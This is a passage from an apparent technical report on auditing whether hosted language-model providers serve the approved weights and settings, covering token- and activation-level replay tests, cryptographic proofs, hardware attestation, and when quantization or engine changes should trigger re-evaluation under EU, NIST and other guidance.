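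CertClaim's false-alarm rate was consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 experimental settings. Its average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six older methods averaged above 0.77. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. CertClaim's AUC was 0.998 for quantized versions but fell to 0.877 for models made by blending the claimed weights with a sibling model's.

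These results depend on what the contract permits. The experiments treated official 8-bit releases as authorized and an official 4-bit release as a substitute. The operator of the 70-billion-parameter assistant approved the 4-bit files, so the contract would have to list them. The test can still flag a provider that honestly uses an unlisted setting. A pass shows only that the list includes the configuration in use, not that this configuration is as safe as the one the developer evaluated.

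### Replaying tokens with a shared seed

An auditor who has the weights and the random seed can check individual tokens. Exact replay needs a deterministic server, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates ordinary rounding differences. The token-level version, Token-DiFR, measures how far each returned token is from the one the reference would have produced with the same random numbers.

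It relies on the way many engines, including vLLM, sample. For each token i in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number u(i) between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise, g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)). It then picks the token with the highest total

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T·g(i),

where ℓ(i) is the logit and T the temperature. This procedure, the Gumbel-Max trick, gives each token the same probability as the usual sampling formula. Once the seed is known, so is all the noise, and the logits determine the choice.

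The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the reference model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again. This gives the reference logits at every position. The auditor adds the noise from the shared seed and finds the token t̂ with the highest total. If the provider returned token t*, the score at that position is

s = min(z(t̂) − z(t*), Δ).

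The cap Δ keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average. It also applies to tokens that top-k or top-p should have excluded, whose difference would otherwise be infinite.

Suppose the reference logits are 5.0 for "Paris" and 4.2 for "Lyon", the noise added to them is 0.3 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.3 and 5.1, so the reference returns "Paris". If the provider also returned "Paris", the score is zero. With the same noise, a 4-bit model might have logits of 4.7 and 4.3, for totals of 5.0 and 5.2. It would then return "Lyon", and the score would be 5.3 − 5.1 = 0.2. A rounding difference of 0.02 couldn't have reversed that choice.

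One such token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from honest deployments. Even a misconfigured model often returns more than 95% of the expected tokens. The table gives the AUC for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with honest runs on two types of GPU.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
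| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The AUC for the 4-bit model is above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones with many false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, the figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

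The auditor still has to decide which differences count as honest, the same kind of decision as writing CertClaim's contract. Running the Qwen model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM changed the scores about as much as an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left those runs out of their main honest group.

At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so the auditor doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with 2,000 prompts and about half a million tokens each. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their deviation. A test at temperature 0 can't show that sampling works at the temperatures customers use.

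For those temperatures, the provider has to accept a seed and use a known sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding. The method requires the weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models, though a developer can use it to check its own closed model.

#### Two tokens with internal fingerprints

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens because it compares the model's internal activations, which differ measurably even when the chosen tokens are the same. Sending thousands of numbers for every token would be expensive, so the provider compresses them:

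f = P·a,

where a is the vector of activations and P is a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. The result f might have 32 numbers or fewer. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so the auditor can compute the same fingerprint on the reference and measure how far apart the two are.

With two tokens from the Qwen model, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was 0.9997, or 0.985 with false alarms limited to 1%. With four tokens, both figures were 1.000. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens.

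Activation-DiFR doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write an arbitrary answer, run it through the correct model and send valid fingerprints. It would still have to run that model, so it would save little by generating the answer with a cheaper one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR for full coverage.

### Proofs about a sample of requests

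Providers of closed models can cooperate with an audit without revealing their weights, for example by marking part of the output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system in which an auditor registers each model in advance and trains a small add-on that makes its reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words. To check a summary later, the auditor needs only its text and the secret key. A match shows that the summary is consistent with the registered model, but a different model could have written the answer.

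*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks the computation that produced an answer. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, which reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from substituting different ones later. For every request, the server records the logits used to choose each token and sends the user a commitment to that record.

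The auditor sends requests like any other customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. To produce the proof, the provider reruns the request on the committed model in 32-bit precision, using the same tokens as the original answer. The proof shows how far the logged logits were from the recomputed ones. It also shows that the logged logits produced the answer and the token count on the bill.

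For Llama 3 70B, the total variation between the two exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions with normal 16-bit serving, 1.7% with 8-bit serving, and 11% with an 8-billion-parameter substitute. The experiments didn't include 4-bit versions, which would probably deviate more than 8-bit ones.

A single request usually isn't enough to detect 8-bit serving. With a very strict threshold, the method caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers, depending on the model and task, and at least 42% of answers from a smaller model. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers would fail, but this is an extrapolation because they tested only thousands of requests.

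Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit has a 1% chance of detecting the cheating in each of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so by the rule of three the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one detection. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000.

The logging reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request on a GPU. At the lower figure, 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 million ordinary answers. That is 0.12% of the daily load for a service with a billion requests a day, but 12 times the daily load for a service with 100,000.

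IMMACULATE does not need special GPUs, but its prototype runs its proofs in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor, so the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this trust with mathematical verification, but they are much slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

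The operator also has to commit to the right model. In the running example, this should be the one with the approved 4-bit weights, because comparing against the 16-bit weights would show the approved quantization as a deviation. The auditor would then need new thresholds that allow for the approved 8-bit cache.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can cover every request. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operator's other software can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the code and model files it loads, then signs a report of the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the release record. A fresh random number in each check prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

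Cai and colleagues see this as a possible way to prove integrity, but it depends on providers adopting it. Guo and colleagues put the overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. They add that only certain Nvidia GPUs support it, so a service that runs on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Inferentia chips would have to rebuild much of its infrastructure to use it.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the hardware manufacturer's design, firmware and keys. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected environment. Otherwise the provider could show a valid report from one machine and answer from another. Attestation verifies which software is running, not whether that software works correctly. A server with a compiler fault like the one that made Anthropic's TPUs drop the most likely token would pass if the faulty code was the released code.

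### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text; samples from a trusted copy | 200–250 answers from each side, under $1 | No large difference on the tested prompts | 8-bit versions, partial substitution |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text; a local copy of the weights | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones | Answers are typical of the reference | 8-bit versions; many 4-bit ones if they answer only some requests |
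| Single-token distributions | Text; a trusted endpoint | 120–600 one-word answers | Habits resemble the claimed model's | 4-bit versions; error rates of 7–11% |
| IRIS | Text; labelled answers from the reference and likely substitutes | 80 queries in the main test, plus preparation | No sign of diversion above the chosen fraction | Close relatives, smaller fractions |
| CertClaim | Use of the coding agent; honest runs in every permitted configuration | At least six agent runs per audit, plus calibration | A permitted configuration explains the evidence | Some blended models; whether that configuration is safe |
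| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed and sampling procedure | 300–1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights, thousands for an 8-bit cache | Computation and sampling match the reference within a tolerance | Individual answers; speculative decoding |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights; fingerprints from the provider | 2–4 tokens for 4-bit weights, about 16 for an 8-bit cache | The right model processed the text | Whether it chose the tokens |
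| SUMMARK | Registration in advance; an add-on at the provider | Training for each model, then a check of the summary text | The summary fits the registered model | Which model wrote the answer |
| IMMACULATE | Commitments, logs and proofs from the provider | Under 1% of throughput, plus about 3,000 slow proofs | Large-scale deviation from the committed model is unlikely | Rare deviations; trust in the enclave |
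| Hardware attestation | Supported chips and the provider's cooperation | About 20% overhead on the H100 | The listed code and files are running | Bugs in that code; trust in the manufacturer |

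## When a serving change calls for a new evaluation

After comparing the served model with the approved one, the auditor must decide whether the existing evaluation still covers the served model. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change would be safest, but some operators change their serving software every few weeks. Official texts cover parts of this decision but don't give a complete procedure. The tests described so far suggest a scheme with four outcomes.

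### From findings to a decision

The auditor can accept a change based on a file check, ask for a short regression suite or a full evaluation, or block the release.

A file check is enough if the operator has already tested the exact combination of files, settings and hardware, for example when it adds a thirteenth identical copy of the 70-billion-parameter assistant or goes back to last month's release. The auditor compares the digests and start-up settings with the release record and doesn't need to send any prompts.

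A regression suite is a fixed set of tests for detecting damage from a change. It suits most changes that don't alter the weights. For the assistant, the suite could compare prompts and logits, test the sampler, and run about 1,900 harmful prompts (enough for a 1-point margin in the earlier example) and a few hundred long inputs.

A full evaluation repeats everything that supported the original approval, including dangerous-capability tests and attacks by human experts. The auditor needs one when a change could affect behaviour that the regression suite doesn't measure.

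The auditor blocks a release if the operator can't show where the files came from, if the build is broken, or if a new failure is too severe to accept under any margin. The block lasts until the operator has fixed the problem and repeated the tests.

The type of change determines where the auditor starts, and the results can then make the outcome stricter.

| Change | Where to start | What would make the outcome stricter |
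|---|---|---|
| Engine upgrade, same weights | Regression suite | A one-sided loss or a large difference in logits: block until engineers find the cause |
| KV cache cut from 16 to 8 bits | Regression suite with extra long inputs and jailbreaks | More lost refusals than the margin allows: full evaluation, or back to 16 bits |
| Weights cut from 16 to 4 bits | Full evaluation of the 4-bit build | A broken build or an unexplained source: block |
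| Pruned and retrained model | Full evaluation, as for a new model | No record of the retraining data: block |

An engine upgrade almost always changes some answers through rounding, so a few changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right don't justify a full evaluation. Larger failures usually need a repair first. For example, fully evaluating the vLLM server that broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls would have wasted time.

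The 8-bit cache is harder to classify because the weights match the approved files but the calculation is approximate. The difference between E4M3 and E5M2 showed that a pass for one 8-bit format doesn't cover another.

The 4-bit weights need a full evaluation because nobody can yet predict which builds will stop refusing requests that the original model refused. The operator can avoid evaluating twice by starting with the 4-bit build. Tests of dangerous capabilities are better run on the 16-bit version, which is usually more capable and so gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. Once the 4-bit build has passed, an exact rebuild needs only a check that the files match, but a build with new calibration text needs a new evaluation.

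Small losses can add up across releases. Suppose each of six updates lowers the assistant's refusal rate by half a percentage point, and the test allows a drop of up to 1 point from the previous release. Every update passes, but the refusal rate falls by 3 points in total. The auditor should therefore compare each release with the approved artifact as well as with the previous release.

A result can also miss the margin only because the test used too few prompts. The auditor then needs more prompts rather than a full evaluation, but should have planned the larger sample in advance, because adding prompts until the model passes makes a false pass more likely.

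### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official text on re-evaluation is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

The chapter doesn't mention quantization, pruning or the KV cache. Whether it applies to such changes depends on its general terms.

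Companies that sign the code must explain to the EU's AI Office, in a Model Report, why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (its behavioural tendencies), which could come from further post-training, new tools or more computing power at inference. Another is a development that undermines the evaluations' external validity (how well they predict behaviour outside the test).

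If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the company has to finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

A pruned and retrained model would probably trigger an update, since retraining is a form of post-training. A 4-bit build would probably trigger one too if it had lost a tenth of its refusals, but probably not if it behaved like the original, so the company has to test the build to find out. Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that the company defines, for example by time, user access or inference compute. A company could make every change of precision a trigger point, but the chapter doesn't require it to.

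A change in speed alone could also call for a new evaluation. The chapter lists rapid inference and the ability to run many copies in parallel among the possible sources of systemic risk. If an optimization let a hacker run ten times as many agents for the same money, the risk could rise even if the model's answers stayed the same.

#### Which version counts as the model

According to the glossary, one model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. "Model" generally refers to all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any widely used ones. A compressed build that serves most customers seems to count as widely used. The Model Report must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ, so a company can't easily treat the 16-bit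 checkpoint as the whole model.

Appendix 2.2 offers a shortcut for a version that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. For each systemic risk, the new version has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
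- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

A version that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the report updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

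Compressed models will usually pass the benchmark condition, because compression tends to lower scores. Passing offers little reassurance if refusals have fallen too, as they did in the layer-pruned models described earlier. The decision then depends mostly on known differences, and a company that never tested the 4-bit build's refusals might not know of any. But the chapter also requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and published studies make the loss of refusals at 4 bits foreseeable, so a company that skipped the test would have trouble defending its conclusion.

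#### Reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible as well as valid. The glossary defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, techniques, code and conditions. This seems to require only matching scores, the weakest of the levels described earlier, and not identical logits or text. A company can show reproducibility by giving the AI Office its evaluation data and code, along with documentation of the computing environment. Useful documentation would include the precision and the engine version.

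### US and international guidance

Other official texts mostly cover how to evaluate or monitor a model, with less on when to repeat an evaluation. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST seems not to have published a final version yet.

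The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes the EU, the US, the UK and seven other countries, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July. The guidance advises outside evaluators to record which provider served the model and any known serving details. It also warns that quantization, engine bugs, wrong chat templates and changes at the provider can degrade a model.

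To catch this, the network recommends checking results on a small exploratory set against published scores and investigating large discrepancies. It suggests two to five items, which is enough to notice gibberish but little else. If a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the most likely result on five questions would change only from four correct to three. The guidance also leaves out tests of refusals and other safeguards, so an auditor has to add them.

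*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report (AI 800-4), draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether service is consistent across the infrastructure. Anthropic's misrouted requests would have been a problem in both categories. The report describes difficulties with monitoring but sets no rules. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and that vendors' rapid releases were hard to keep up with.

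SR 11-7, issued in 2011, gave American banks guidance on validating their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, although banks should still decide on suitable controls for such systems. An auditor therefore can't cite either document as current guidance for language models.

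Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It isn't clear whether the audits will cover serving changes, and an annual audit could review most of these changes only after they are released.

### Proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall consider terms such as "material change" too vague. They report that the Commission's guidelines set a computing threshold for modifications, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Quantization takes so little computing that it would probably fall far below any such threshold. They instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

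| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark shift beyond a set threshold, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, inference-compute budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

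Any numerical thresholds would still have to be negotiated. The component list also omits quantization, cache precision and engine versions. Abraham and Bucknall class quantization as a change to the model itself, so a new 4-bit build would call for a new evaluation only if it met the capability or drift trigger. Someone would have to test the build to find out whether it did, and the component trigger would not prompt that test.

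Adding precision, cache policy and engine version to the list would close the gap. A change to any of them could trigger the regression suite, and the company would use the results to decide whether it also has to update its documentation or repeat the full evaluation.

If the tests are fixed, companies may tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Outsiders also need permission to test, and six of the nine companies in the scorecard restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader rules against using the service to build competing products. The paper therefore proposes legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

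#### Naming the deployed configuration

Ferrara (2026) makes a simpler proposal in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*. Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact tested, so evaluators should record that artifact's precision and configuration, and developers should re-evaluate quantized builds with open-ended questions in several languages.

Ferrara tested several open-weight models at different levels of compression. The models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. But when users asked open-ended questions, such as whether to enforce a strict schedule at workshops in Lisbon and Havana, roughly a quarter of the answers contained stereotypes.

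That rate stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels, and Ferrara concedes that the effect of stronger compression depends on which judge model does the scoring. The results therefore support the claim that short tests miss bias more strongly than the claim that compression causes it. The studies of AWQ and GPTQ also showed that refusals don't survive compression in every build.

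Naming the configuration is useful regardless of those results. If an evaluation report states the precision, a customer who gets a 4-bit build can see whether the report covers it. But a short label isn't enough, because in the cases Ferrara examined, precision labels understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

### The burden of re-evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object that triggers would raise costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. For most systemic risks, the EU chapter considers it appropriate to give an evaluation team at least 20 business days. If an operator upgraded its engine every two weeks and fully evaluated each version, two more upgrades would be due by the end of even a 20-day evaluation.

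Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. So such rules are possible, but aircraft, drugs and medical devices usually change much less often than an inference engine.

Most changes don't need a full evaluation. The European Commission's chapter makes scrutiny proportionate to the risk and doesn't require companies to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. A regression suite is also far quicker than a full evaluation. Running the 15-hour Kimi Vendor Verifier every two weeks would occupy its two servers for about 16 days a year. The operator would have to add refusal tests, but the total would still be manageable for a large service.

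#### Approving a range in advance

An operator could reduce the delay further by testing several configurations before it needs them. Suppose it evaluates the 4-bit assistant in all eight combinations of two cache precisions, two engine versions and either one or two chips. It can then switch between these combinations after checking the files and settings, which takes minutes.

The operator has to test every combination it plans to use, because testing only the extremes can miss faults in between. Anthropic's top-k bug, for example, appeared only at certain batch sizes. With 1,900 harmful prompts per combination, the refusal test needs 15,200 answers, which is a small job for a busy service. The list of combinations resembles the contract used by CertClaim, the method for checking coding agents, except that the operator would add a combination only after it had passed.

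The EU chapter doesn't mention such ranges explicitly, but it allows them. The Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A company could include the use of any precision or cache format outside the tested list among those conditions. Using one would then be grounds for updating the report under Measure 7.6.

#### Confidentiality

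Companies may regard their compression recipes and routing rules as trade secrets, and publishing every serving detail could help attackers find a weak configuration. The EU chapter addresses this by giving the AI Office the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The Office must keep the report confidential, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from any public summary, so customers may learn very little.

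Publishing the precision seems a reasonable minimum, since Together AI already does it. Sharing logs is harder. Rao and colleagues cite work noting that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent this.

#### Urgent fixes

Requiring a full evaluation before every change could keep a faulty server running. If Anthropic had needed 20 business days to evaluate its routing fix, some users would have received bad answers for about another month.

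Going back to an approved release avoids this problem because it needs only a file check. If no earlier release is safe, for example because a security flaw affects them all, the operator can run the regression suite, release the fix to a small share of traffic and complete the longer tests afterwards. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, provided that the bank tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

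The EU chapter is stricter about changes that trigger an update. It doesn't allow a company to postpone the risk assessment, but the company may send its report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

A repair that only restores the behaviour already assessed probably wouldn't trigger an update to the assessment. A repair that also changes the model, such as retraining it to stop a dangerous jailbreak, is more difficult. If that change is material, the company can't release the retrained model until the assessment is complete. In the meantime, the company has to restrict the old model, withdraw it or find another way to block the jailbreak.
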